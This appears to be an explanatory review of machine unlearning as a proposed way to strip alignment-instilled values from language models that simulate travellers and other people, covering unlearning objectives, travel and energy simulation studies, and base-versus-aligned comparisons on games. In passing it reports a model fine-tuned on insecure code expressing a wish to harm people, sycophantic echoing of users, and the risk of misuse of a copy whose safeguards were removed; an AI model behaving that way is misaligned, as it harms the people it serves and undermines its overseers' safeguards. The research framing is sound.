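# Machine unlearning as a way to correct simulated human behaviour in language models while keeping deployment responsible

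## Background: simulated people, alignment training and machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned particular data, knowledge or behaviour. Computer scientists developed it to honour requests to delete personal data. In 2024 transport modellers suggested using it instead to remove values that training instils in a language model, when that model stands in for real people.

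Researchers already use language models to stand in for travellers, students, voters and households. A domain simulation models people in one field of activity, such as travel. If training makes simulated travellers greener or more obliging than real ones, the simulation has a value distortion, which is a systematic gap between simulated and real behaviour caused by values instilled in training. Whether unlearning could close that gap depends on where those values are stored in the model, which in turn depends on how the model acquired them.

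### How a language model acquires its habits

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. After "She was late for work, so she took the", it might assign 0.5 to "car" and 0.3 to "bus", and spread the remaining 0.2 over thousands of other tokens. To write, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

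The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training compares the model's probabilities with real text and scores each word by its loss:

loss = −log p(actual next word | all the words before it)

The loss is 0.69 for a word the model gave a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 for a word it gave 0.05. After each batch of text, the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

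Pretraining repeats this over an enormous collection of books, news, code and online discussion to produce a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that predicting such text well requires a model of the people in it. Their example is a story generated by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was made by their employer, Anthropic. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and David writes a lukewarm reference. A base model can continue a selfish character's story as well as a generous one's, which makes it interesting to anyone who wants to simulate a population.

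Alignment training then makes the model helpful, harmless and agreeable to human raters. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust its parameters to make good replies more probable and inaccurate or harmful ones less probable. In the best-known version, people rate alternative answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the language model to give answers with high predicted ratings.

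Marks and his co-authors think of this second stage as selecting and refining one character, "the Assistant", from the many that pretraining supplied. If they are right, training has already shifted the model's probabilities towards someone polite and conscientious before a user asks it to play an inconsiderate commuter. This is a reason to expect value distortion, but they did not measure it or study simulated populations, and they are unsure how complete their account is.

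### From a prompt to a simulated person

A simulated agent is a language model prompted to act as a particular person or household in a simulation, with no change to its parameters. A program builds the prompt from a profile, a description of the situation, some memories and a question, and treats the model's continuation as the agent's next action.

The standard design comes from Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*. They populated a small virtual town with 25 agents, all running on ChatGPT, and wrote one paragraph about each agent's occupation and relationships. A full life history would not have fitted into the model's input. So the program kept a running record of each agent's experiences in plain language, the memory stream, and for each decision retrieved the entries that scored well on recency, importance and relevance. From time to time the model also wrote reflections,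 which are general conclusions from the stored memories, as well as plans for the day, and the program put both back into the stream. When the researchers gave one agent the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party, invitations spread over two simulated days and agents turned up at the right time. (Park and colleagues call verbs such as these a shorthand, with no suggestion of human-like agency.)

One of the agents' most common errors was speaking or behaving too formally, which Park and colleagues attribute to the underlying language model. Giving the agents a profile and a memory did not remove this habit. Yet according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), one word in a personality description, or a small change in how the program weights memories, can fundamentally alter what an agent does. A profile alone is therefore an unreliable way to control an agent's behaviour.

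Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, write an agent's behaviour as a random draw, which in words looks like this:

next activity ~ π( · | past activities, observations, environment, persona)

The rule π assigns probabilities to actions given the circumstances. The prompt supplies everything to the right of the bar, and π contains what the model learned in training. One can therefore try to correct a simulated agent by changing the prompt or by changing π. Unlearning in the usual sense changes π.

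A simulation is judged by its behavioural fidelity, which is how closely simulated choices match those of real people in average, in spread and in response to change. A simulation can do well on one of these and badly on another. Cheng and colleagues filmed a shared office for 43 hours, then simulated the five workers for whom they had enough footage, testing six ways of informing the model about them. Giving the model statistics on real activity patterns produced the most realistic overall mix of activities, but it also split the simulated days into too many short episodes and made each worker too regular from one day to the next. Good agreement for the group could also hide errors about individuals. Five people in one office is a tiny sample, but it is enough to show that an accurate average does not guarantee accuracy in other respects. Correcting the share of bus trips in a travel simulation,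 for example, might still leave every traveller too predictable.

### Unlearning as data deletion

Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. The paper describes how a member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". News about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone even after he deleted the search from his history, because the system had kept what it inferred from the search.

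Cao and Yang judged a remedy by how completely and how quickly it undid such effects. Retraining the model without the unwanted record is complete but slow, and took more than a day with one malware detector. Their alternative stored the model as a few sums over the training data. To forget a record, they subtracted its contribution from each sum and updated the model, which took less than a second. This method does not carry over to large language models because nobody can write one as a few sums.

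Privacy law was the main motivation for machine unlearning. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that machine-learning researchers often read the article as also covering models trained on the data, though that reading is still contested. The same problem arose in medical research. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) begins with an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used, but researchers had already trained thousands of models on it.

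Ginart and colleagues turned the request into a definition. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, meaning the examples whose influence is to go. Then unlearning is exact if

Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(D without F)

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. The ideal result is the model that training would have produced without the forget set. Retraining from scratch without that set achieves this by construction, and the only objection is the computation it requires.

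Retraining a large language model without the deleted data is usually too expensive. Some designs reduce the cost by splitting the data into portions and training a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion affects only one sub-model, but developers have to plan for this before training begins. Other developers use approximate methods. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, express this relaxed standard as a distance between the unlearned and the retrained model that must stay below a chosen tolerance. Developers often cannot confirm that they have met this standard, because measuring the distance requires a retrained model. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed the main families of methods up to the middle of 2026 and found none that produced the equivalent of a retrained model.

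### The general objective

What most methods do in practice is train the model a little further, with two aims at once: raise the loss on the forget set and hold behaviour steady on a retain set, the examples on which behaviour must stay the same. In the simplest version this means choosing parameters θ that

minimise −Loss(forget set; θ) + λ × Loss(retain set; θ)

The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the forget-set text less probable, while the second term still trains the model to predict the retain-set text. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes this reversed training as notoriously unstable in large models and prone to damaging unrelated abilities. Much of the later work consists of loss functions that reduce these problems.

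Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give a more general form, in which the developer supplies a replacement answer for each forget-set prompt:

minimise Loss(replacement answers on the forget set; θ) + λ × Loss(retain set; θ)

The replacement may be "I don't know" or a neutral substitute. For example, researchers trying to make a model forget the Harry Potter books replaced "Quidditch" with the invented word "Skyball".

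The choice between the two forms matters a lot for simulation. Suppose a model gives "bus" a probability of 0.6 when 30 per cent of real commuters take the bus. Reversed training on examples of bus choices raises their loss from 0.51 to 1.20, at which point the probability is right. But the forget term has no stopping point there, so further steps lower the probability to 0.03, where the loss is 3.5, and on towards zero. A privacy officer wants that result, but a transport modeller wants 30 per cent and has to get it from replacement answers in the right proportions, from the retain set, or by stopping early after a comparison with survey data.

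### Three tests of success

An unlearning step has to pass three tests: the target is gone, the rest is kept, and the removal lasts.

Testing whether a model has forgotten the target requires more than the prompts used in training. Liu and colleagues recommend paraphrases and questions that reach the target through several steps of reasoning, and they cite evidence that forgetting achieved with English examples may not hold in other languages.

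Hard cases matter for the second test too, because damage is most likely close to the target. Liu and colleagues suggest removing knowledge of economics and then checking knowledge of econometrics. Sometimes the knowledge to be removed overlaps with the knowledge to be kept. A question about treating migraine with Botox is ordinary medicine, but it draws on knowledge about a toxin that a developer may want to remove from the model. Any change in behaviour outside the target counts as spillover.

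The third test is whether the unlearned item stays gone after further training. A model may show no sign of the item and then produce it again after a little more training, an effect known as relearning. Researchers disagree about whether relearning shows that the item was hidden rather than removed.

A comparison by Lizzo and Heck shows how the first two tests can conflict. It uses a benchmark called TOFU, which consists of question-and-answer profiles of invented authors. Researchers train a model on the profiles and then try to remove some of them. Because the authors are fictitious, the profiles cannot occur in the model's earlier training data, so researchers can easily train a reference model that never saw the profiles to be forgotten. Simple reversed training failed to produce convincing forgetting whether the forget set held 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the profiles. A more careful method,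 negative preference optimization, succeeded at all three sizes, but the model's general usefulness fell sharply as the forget set grew. Lizzo and Heck's own method did well on both tests. These results concern facts about imaginary people, which are an unusually well-defined target for unlearning.

### Why a value is harder to remove than a document

To make a model unlearn a document, a developer can search the training data and list the relevant passages, which form the forget set. Developers cannot compile such a list for a value. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the problem with Spiderman. A developer can delete every copyrighted picture of him that turns up and retrain the model, but photographs of people in Halloween costumes remain. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody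 meant to lose. A preference for public transport is even harder to delimit than Spiderman. It might come from newspaper columns, urban-planning textbooks, or raters who liked considerate answers to questions unrelated to travel.

The last possibility is plausible. Marks and colleagues review experiments in which training a model only to write insecure code led it to express a wish to harm people. The same code did not cause this broad change when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. So a training example can affect behaviour well beyond its topic, and the effect can depend on how the example is framed. Inspecting only the topic will miss this. Shankar and colleagues raise a related difficulty about hallucinations, the confident false statements that models produce. Hallucinations arise from entangled associations, so there is no particular training example to remove.

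People who want to unlearn a behaviour therefore usually write or generate a forget set of examples that display it, whether or not the model ever trained on them. Liu and colleagues accept this as normal practice. Yoon and colleagues object to calling it machine unlearning, because they think the term should apply only where there is a precisely specified part of the training data and a comparison with retraining. "Forget harmful behaviour" meets neither condition, because somebody must first decide whether it covers instructions for a bomb or also the chemistry behind them, and that is a policy decision. They would tolerate a qualified term such as "behaviour unlearning" if its users stated what they guarantee. The travel proposal needs the wider sense of the word, so it gives up the exact definition.

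When retraining is infeasible, Yoon and colleagues recommend replacing the retrained model with the strongest version of the model from before the forget set was introduced. For values that stem from alignment training, that would be the base model. But the base model also lacks everything else that alignment training added, including safeguards, so matching it would mean deleting far more than intended. It also may not make the same choices as real commuters. Unlearning is meant to match a model with a different training history, whereas behavioural fidelity means matching actual people, so an unlearning step could pass all three tests and still make a simulation less accurate.

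A behaviour may be unwanted in only some uses of a model, whereas a document that must be removed for legal reasons must be removed from all of them. A planner may want simulated commuters who are sometimes selfish, and also want the same model to give honest, considerate help in writing up the results. The agreeableness that is a fault in the commuters is useful in the assistant, and both depend on the same parameters. Responsible deployment means that the model's safeguards still work where they are needed and that its outputs do not mislead or harm.

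### Neighbouring techniques

Several other methods change what a model produces, and researchers sometimes call them unlearning too. The example of the commuter who takes the bus too often shows how they differ.

Prompting adds a sentence to the profile, such as "You own a car and dislike waiting." It doesn't change the parameters, so the old tendency remains in the model and may show whenever the prompt fails to override it.

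Ordinary fine-tuning continues training on examples of the desired behaviour, such as several thousand real travel diaries, so that the model learns to imitate them. Most unlearning methods are also a kind of fine-tuning, so the difference is small. Unlearning aims to remove something specific from the model while leaving everything else unchanged.

Editing replaces one stored association with another. If a model has stored the bus fare as two euros and the operator now charges three, an edit can update the figure. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two methods by whether they have to supply a new answer, which editing does and unlearning does not. Correcting the fare would not remove an inclination to choose the bus, which is not a single association.

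A filter checks the output after the model produces it. It could discard every reply in which a simulated commuter lectures about carbon emissions, which would make the transcripts read more naturally, but the commuters who don't mention emissions would still take the bus too often. Filters also need information about what they block. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter must be able to recognise Spiderman to stop pictures of him, so the system as a whole still contains that information.

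## The 2024 proposal for travel simulations

Transport planners have simulated individual travellers since the 1990s. In an agent-based model, each simulated person or household chooses where, when and how to travel, and a traffic simulator calculates the resulting delays. Conventional models determine these choices with fixed rules or equations. Calibrating them requires household surveys, taxi records and smart-card data from the region, and many planning agencies lack the data, money or staff. In *Toward LLM-Agent-Based Modeling of Transportation Systems*, Liu, Yang and Yin (2025) propose using a language model to make the choices instead. They expect its training on human writing to reduce the need for local data.

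Their paper first appeared in 2024, and the passage on unlearning cited here is from the April 2025 revision. In their design, a program keeps a profile and a memory for every agent, much as Park and colleagues did for their small town. Each simulated day, the model writes an activity plan and turns it into a list of trips. The traffic simulator returns the travel times, and the program adds them to the agent's memory for the next day.

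### A suggestion without an experiment

Liu, Yang and Yin mention unlearning once, in a list of directions for future research. Under the heading "Realigning values for travel behavior representation", they note that developers train models to follow socially desirable norms to prevent harmful or offensive content. They suspect that this training also makes models "overemphasize certain value-driven behaviors" compared with real people. They therefore suggest investigating unlearning as a way to realign the simulated travel behaviour while keeping deployment "ethical and responsible".

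The proposal does not name the behaviours to remove, specify what the forget set would contain or define responsible deployment, and it includes no experiment. As evidence of distortion, it cites a study of theory of mind (the ability to infer what other people think) and earlier work by the same authors on how GPT-4 chooses between means of transport.

An earlier draft describes another way safety training could distort a simulation. A model trained to avoid offence tends to give conservative, neutral answers, so its simulated travellers may be too similar even if their average behaviour is right. The revision attributes this uniformity to language models predicting the most probable next word. That explanation is incomplete, because the pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. A base model whose words are sampled from those probabilities should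 therefore reproduce much of the variety in its training text. If an aligned model does not, alignment training is a plausible cause.

Wang, Ma and colleagues had already argued in 2023, in *A Survey on Large Language Model Based Autonomous Agents*, that a simulator should honestly depict people with bad values too. People run simulations to discover problems, and a simulated society in which everyone behaves well would reveal few. Their example is an agent that plans to make a bomb, which researchers could observe to learn how to stop a real bomber. They hoped to realign models through prompts. Transport planners are mostly concerned with milder bad behaviour, such as dodging fares or parking in a bus lane, but a planner who wants to know whether ticket barriers would pay for themselves still needs some agents who would jump them.

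### The demonstration

Liu, Yang and Yin tested whether their framework could work by using OpenAI's GPT-4o to simulate ten households over 21 days. In each household, a father had to get to work and a child to school by 8:00. The model included both trips in every daily plan. The fathers arrived very late on the first day, but the agents adjusted their departure times, and by day 21 most fathers arrived at almost exactly 8:00.

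Most households shopped for groceries periodically, 1.3 times a week on average. One household, whose profile placed a higher value on fresh groceries, shopped 19 times in the 21 days. Another had a strong preference for outdoor exercise and went out every day. The authors take this as a sign that the model interpreted the profiles correctly. But the model may also have exaggerated them, since many people who like fresh vegetables do not shop daily. Checking this would require data on real households, and the authors judged these patterns only by whether they seemed plausible.

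The instructions required every household to drive. The earlier draft instead simulated 40 commuters passing through the same bottleneck on 40 days, who chose only their departure times. Neither simulation could have detected a distortion in the choice of transport, such as an excessive preference for buses or bicycles.

### What simulated travellers choose

Evidence on that choice comes from other work by the same group. Liu, Li and Yin (2025), in *Aligning LLM with human travel choices*, used a Swiss survey whose respondents chose between a car, a train and the Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground line. They gave GPT-4o each respondent's personal details and the price, duration and frequency of each option, and asked it to predict the choice. They also fitted a conventional logit model, an equation that turns the attributes of each option into a probability of choosing it. The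 predictions for 400 choices came out as follows:

| | Train | Swissmetro | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 6.0% | 53.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.3% | 70.0% | 26.7% |
| Conventional logit model | 2.0% | 77.5% | 20.5% |

GPT-4o underestimated the share of people travelling by car by 14 percentage points and the train's share by almost half. A green bias could explain the first error, but a general preference for public transport should not lower the train's share. Liu, Li and Yin suggest that GPT-4o may instead give the most weight to travel time, a tendency they had also found in GPT-4 in the study that the unlearning proposal cites. Training a model to be harmless would not obviously make it favour speed.

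The logit model had no alignment training, yet it made the same errors as GPT-4o, only larger. The counting method may explain this. If every traveller has a 60 per cent chance of taking the Swissmetro and the modeller records only each traveller's most likely choice, the predicted share is 100 per cent instead of 60. Alignment may still have affected GPT-4o's answers, but an error in the expected direction is weak evidence of instilled values, because the logit model has no such values and makes the same error.

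Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, measured how GPT-4o trades time against money. They described 128 combinations of traveller and trip purpose and, for each, had the model rank 13 driving options 60 times. The options differed in price, duration and whether there were trucks on the road. From the rankings the researchers estimated the utility, or attractiveness, of an option:

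utility = β₁ × cost + β₂ × time + β₃ × trucks + random error

The value of travel time, β₂ / β₁, is the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. For GPT-4o it averaged $7.92, within the range of $6.02 to $10.56 from a study that offered people the same options. This agreement depends on the options offered. According to the fitted equations, a woman in her twenties with a degree and a wage of $25 an hour, travelling on business, would value an hour at about $8 with the original prices and about $43 with the highest prices tested. People's stated values also rise with the prices in the questionnaire, so this dependence is not itself a fault, but it means that a single matching average proves little.

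GPT-4o did worse at simulating how income affects the value of travel time. When the wage in the profile rose from $15 to $50 an hour, the value of an hour's travel rose only from $6.74 to $8.77. That is an elasticity of about 0.22, meaning that a 10 per cent rise in income raises the value of time by roughly 2 per cent. The elasticity stayed below 0.3 in every version of the experiment, which Yan and colleagues report is significantly lower than in people. It was also nearly the same for business, commuting and leisure trips, whereas in people it varies with the purpose. The simulated travellers respond too little to their circumstances, and nothing in this pattern suggests that a moral value is the reason.

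*GTA* (2026), a simulation of city traffic, comes closest among the travel studies to showing the suspected distortion. Its agents cycled often, lived healthily and seldom went out at night, whatever their income or background. The paper calls this "role model behavior" and attributes it to both the training data and the training objectives. It also reports that replacing Llama 3.1 with Qwen2.5 could change the mix of transport considerably under otherwise identical conditions. A correction developed for one model may therefore not suit another.

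### Are the models greener than people?

Household energy is a similar case. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025) compared several models with people who had answered a survey about heating their homes. In every scenario, the simulated respondents were biased against gas boilers and against going without retrofits such as better insulation. The bias was clearest in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The authors think training towards socially desirable traits may be responsible. They add that people who answer surveys also like to appear more virtuous than they are. If so, the gap between the models' choices and what people actually install is wider than the study measured.

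Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, measured environmental attitudes directly by asking 31 widely used models 17 questions from a survey of 2,552 German adults. Seven questions were about feelings, such as worry about the conditions left to future generations, and ten were about beliefs, such as how to treat natural resources. Nineteen models scored above the German average on both scales, and four scored below it on both. Most of the differences were modest. Twenty-two models were within one standard deviation of the average, as are about two thirds of Germans.

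The models' answers about money were less radical. Most models estimated the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide at between 50 and 200 euros, while the German Environment Agency estimates the damage at 300 euros. Eleven gave figures of up to 100 euros, not far from the price of an EU emission permit, which averaged about 73 euros in 2025.

Kunkel and colleagues' results are good evidence that many models express greener attitudes than the average German. They are weaker evidence about simulated trips, because the main comparison did not assign the models a persona, and people with green opinions often drive. The results also don't identify the cause, because the study compared models with people. Showing an effect of alignment training requires comparing a base model with the aligned model made from it, and none of the travel and heating studies reports such a comparison.

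### What would have to be true

The proposal depends on four premises:

1. Alignment training causes the gap between simulated and real travel behaviour.
2. Whatever causes the gap can be separated from the rest of the model's behaviour.
3. Unlearning removes it.
4. The model's safeguards survive the removal.

The travel studies do not settle the first premise because the gap has several other possible causes. The bias may come from the pretraining text, in which case a base model would also have it. The prompt may also give a traveller's age and income but leave out a bad knee, a free parking space or ten years of driving habit, so the model has little reason to predict that the traveller will drive. Unlearning a value acquired in alignment training would fix neither problem. Researchers have since compared how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predict human choices, though mostly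 in games and not in travel.

Some of the results in *Greener Than Humans?* make separation look difficult. The model's environmental attitudes changed when the researchers assigned it a role, such as a company's chief financial officer, and also when the user claimed to hold that role. The second effect is sycophancy, the tendency to echo the user's apparent beliefs. The model's greenness therefore depends partly on who seems to be asking, and trying to remove it may affect the same tendency that makes the model follow a persona. Without that tendency, the agents in a simulation would ignore their profiles.

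The third premise also raises a practical difficulty because unlearning changes a model's parameters. The demonstration and both of the group's experiments used GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered as a service without releasing its parameters. A transport agency would have to switch to a model with published parameters or persuade a developer to do the unlearning. Switching models could itself change the simulated travel behaviour, as the comparison of Llama and Qwen showed.

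Even if all four premises hold, the simulated travellers may not choose as real commuters do. A model that no longer favoured buses might still give too much weight to speed and too little to income. Liu, Yang and Yin seem aware that correcting the agents will take time, since they recommend a near-term hybrid in which conventional equations predict the choice of transport.

### Three readings of "responsible deployment"

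The fourth premise is hard to test until someone decides what responsible deployment requires. On one reading, the model must still refuse harmful requests when it is used outside simulations, for instance when a transport agency also uses it to answer letters from the public. Researchers can test this by sending the model the same harmful requests before and after unlearning.

Responsible deployment could also mean that the simulation should not misrepresent a group, particularly one that will have to live with the resulting policy. Liu, Yang and Yin list the misrepresentation of groups as a separate research problem, next to the item on values, so they may not have meant to include it here, but it still matters in practice. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, GPT-4o valued an hour of travel at 45 per cent of the wage for travellers earning $15 an hour, while the human study put the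 figure between 14 and 26 per cent. Agents like these would make low-paid drivers look much too willing to pay for a fast lane. A model that refuses every harmful request could therefore still mislead a city about whom a toll would hurt. Unlearning might also cause new such errors, for example by making the poorer agents more antisocial than the richer ones.

The remaining danger is misuse of the altered copy. Someone could obtain a model that has unlearned a norm against antisocial behaviour and use it for something other than traffic simulation. The danger is serious for the bomb-planning agent that Wang and colleagues had in mind, though slight for a model that has only lost a liking for bicycles. Testing the model's answers cannot prevent misuse, so protection depends on who holds the file and who may run it.

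The first and last of these aims are hard to satisfy together. If the agency alters only a separate copy for simulation, its public assistant's refusals are unaffected, but it has to guard the altered copy. If it uses one model for everything, there is no extra copy to guard, but the unlearning has to be precise enough to leave the safeguards intact. Neither arrangement makes the simulated groups more accurate.

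### When a simple correction is enough

Some distortions do not call for unlearning at all. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a city is considering a toll on drivers, and the share of travellers who use public transport follows a logit curve:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)), where V = −1.5 + 0.3 × toll

V is the utility of public transport relative to driving, and the toll is in dollars. The constant, −1.5, reflects how travellers feel about public transport when there is no toll. The slope, 0.3, reflects how strongly they respond to a toll. Without a toll, V is −1.5 and public transport's share is 18 per cent. A toll of 5 dollars raises V to 0 and the share to 50 per cent.

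Now suppose that the simulated travellers are too fond of public transport but respond correctly to prices, with V = −0.5 + 0.3 × toll. They predict a share of 38 per cent without the toll. The planner learns from a survey that the real share is 18 per cent and recalibrates the agents by subtracting 1 from their constant. Their curve then matches the real one, so they predict the right share at any toll.

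A different set of agents has V = −0.5 + 0.1 × toll. They also predict 38 per cent without a toll, so a survey taken before the toll cannot tell them apart from the others. The planner makes the same correction, and it fails:

| | No toll | 5-dollar toll | 5-dollar toll, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real travellers | 18% | 50% | |
| Agents with −0.5 + 0.3 × toll | 38% | 73% | 50% |
| Agents with −0.5 + 0.1 × toll | 38% | 50% | 27% |

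After recalibration, the less responsive agents match the survey perfectly but predict a share of 27 per cent under the toll. In a city with 100,000 commuters, the planner would provide for 27,000 passengers, but 50,000 would turn up. Before recalibration, these agents happened to give the right answer for a 5-dollar toll because their two errors cancelled out. Recalibration corrected the error in the average but left the other in place.

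A new constant is enough to correct the first kind of distortion but not the second, which is an error in the slope. If the city had charged tolls before, the planner could estimate the slope from that experience as well. But planners often use a simulation because they have no such experience, and then an error in the slope goes unnoticed.

GPT-4o's weak response to income resembles this second kind of distortion, although Yan and colleagues varied wages and the prices of driving options, not a toll that might push drivers onto a bus. The excessive greenness that the proposal addresses could be of either kind. It might add a fixed liking for the bus or make agents so attached to the bus that they hardly respond to its price. A forget set of statements praising public transport would most naturally reduce the fixed liking, but the planner can already subtract that, so unlearning would be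 worthwhile only if it corrected the response to the toll.

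## How alignment changes predictions of human choices: 120 pairs of models

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares base models with aligned ones, which the travel studies did not do. It tests 120 pairs, though on games instead of travel.

The researchers started from an old distinction in the social sciences between normative theories, which describe how people should choose, and descriptive theories, which describe how they do choose. Raters reward answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, but people also bluff and retaliate. The researchers therefore expected alignment training to improve predictions where people behave roughly as they should, and to worsen them elsewhere.

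### The games and the measurement

The data consist of 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of game, each lasting several rounds:

- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value from round to round. The human accepts or rejects each offer, and both players get nothing if they never agree.
- In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product to a human buyer, who decides whether to buy. This happens 20 times, so the buyer can learn how far to trust the seller.
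- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers. The human can accept, reject, or trade with an outsider for no gain.
- The repeated matrix games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, and the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different options. People played each for ten rounds.

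For every decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the true history of the game up to that point, followed by an unfinished line of code with a gap for the decision. They generated no text. They read the probabilities that the model assigned to the permitted answers and rescaled them to add up to one:

predicted chance of accepting = p("accept") / (p("accept") + p("reject"))

They then correlated these predictions with what people did. In each pair, the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. The researchers excluded a pair from a game if either model gave the permitted answers less than 80 per cent of its probability on average, or if both models had correlations below 0.3. That left 235 of 480 possible comparisons:

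| | Human decisions | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| All four | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

The ratio of almost ten to one is partly due to the exclusions. Without them, the base models still won 380 to 100. The pairs are also not fully independent, since 32 of the 120 belong to the Qwen family. But base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, and their lead in correlation tended to grow with model size.

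Prompt format does not explain the result either. In the main comparison, base models received plain text and aligned models received the same text in the chat format they were trained on. The base models also won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format.

Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with real choices, but it does not detect a constant error in the average. A model that predicts 80 per cent cooperation where people cooperate 20 per cent of the time, and 90 where they cooperate 30, could have a perfect correlation. The 213 wins are therefore mainly evidence about how well models predict people's response to circumstances, which is only one part of behavioural fidelity. The models being compared were also mediocre predictors; in bargaining, no base model's correlation exceeded 0.45.

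### Where aligned models predict better

The base models' advantage is missing from the opening round. Shapira and colleagues split three of the games by round and counted wins again (base to aligned):

| | Round 1 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |

The aligned models' lead in round one is statistically significant only in bargaining, but the change from the first round to later rounds is striking in all three settings.

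To see whether the missing history was responsible, the researchers tested the models on 2,416 matrix games that people play only once, using about 93,000 human decisions. Aligned models predicted the decisions better than base models in 57 comparisons and worse in 14, and they led in all 12 types of game. The researchers also calculated each game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Human choices and aligned models' predictions both stayed fairly close to the equilibrium, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models.

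In the paper's pair-by-pair listing for one-shot games, no model's correlation with human choices exceeds 0.16. Applying the usual threshold of 0.3 to those figures would exclude every pair, yet 71 remained. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the one-shot result deserves less weight than its lopsided score suggests.

The third reversal appeared in a task without an opponent, in which people chose between two lotteries, each described by its prizes and their probabilities. Across 1,001 of these problems, the aligned model had the higher correlation with human choices in 62 comparisons and the base model in 28. The correlations are much higher here, often above 0.6, so these comparisons are between models that predict reasonably well. The Qwen family showed the opposite pattern, with the base model ahead in 21 of 32 pairs and the aligned model in eight.

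This explanation uses "normative" to cover both what raters approve of and equilibrium play, which can differ. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, raters approve of cooperation, but at equilibrium both players defect. A model that has moved towards the equilibrium has therefore not necessarily moved towards what raters like. The explanation requires both shifts, but the study measured only the shift towards equilibrium.

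### Lost ability or changed inclination?

The aligned models' success with lotteries and opening rounds suggests that alignment training didn't simply damage them, since damage should have made their predictions worse everywhere. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the relevant knowledge is still in the model and that alignment changes which patterns of behaviour it expresses. If they are right, this is good news for unlearning, because there would be intact knowledge to uncover.

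Alignment training may have only weakened the models' ability to continue a pattern from a long record, without instilling any particular value. Pretraining teaches this skill, and every setting in which base models predict better has a history. The authors leave open which feature of repeated play gives base models their advantage. If the cause is that aligned models use history less well, removing a preference for cooperation would not fix it.

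Rewording the prompt did little to reduce the base models' advantage. The researchers tried ten versions in bargaining and negotiation, and base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They won 105 to 3 when models were told to predict what a participant had decided, and 100 to 6 when models were told to maximise personal gain. Telling a model to be selfish may do little because it pushes all predictions in the same direction, but the correlation depends on distinguishing the offers people refuse from those they accept.

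Some models respond to the difference between predicting and judging. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) compares prompts that ask what will happen to people from different groups with prompts that ask what should happen. The better-calibrated models distinguished between groups when predicting and treated them equally when deciding. But when the researchers removed the wording that marked a prompt as descriptive, two of six models no longer showed this pattern. An instruction to describe can therefore help, though the effect may be fragile, and recognising such an instruction is easier than knowing how people bargain.

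### Checking against other human data

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled a much larger collection of transcripts from psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They scored models by the loss on each human response, the same quantity that pretraining minimises. Training after pretraining made the fit worse in every experimental domain. The effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. They grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were improving. Adding a participant's age, nationality and other details to the prompt made almost no difference to predictions about individuals.

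The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. A transcript covers a whole session, so a model predicts most responses with the same person's earlier ones in context, as in the later rounds of the games. The loss also penalises overconfidence, which has little effect on a correlation, so an aligned model could rank lotteries as people do and still incur a high loss.

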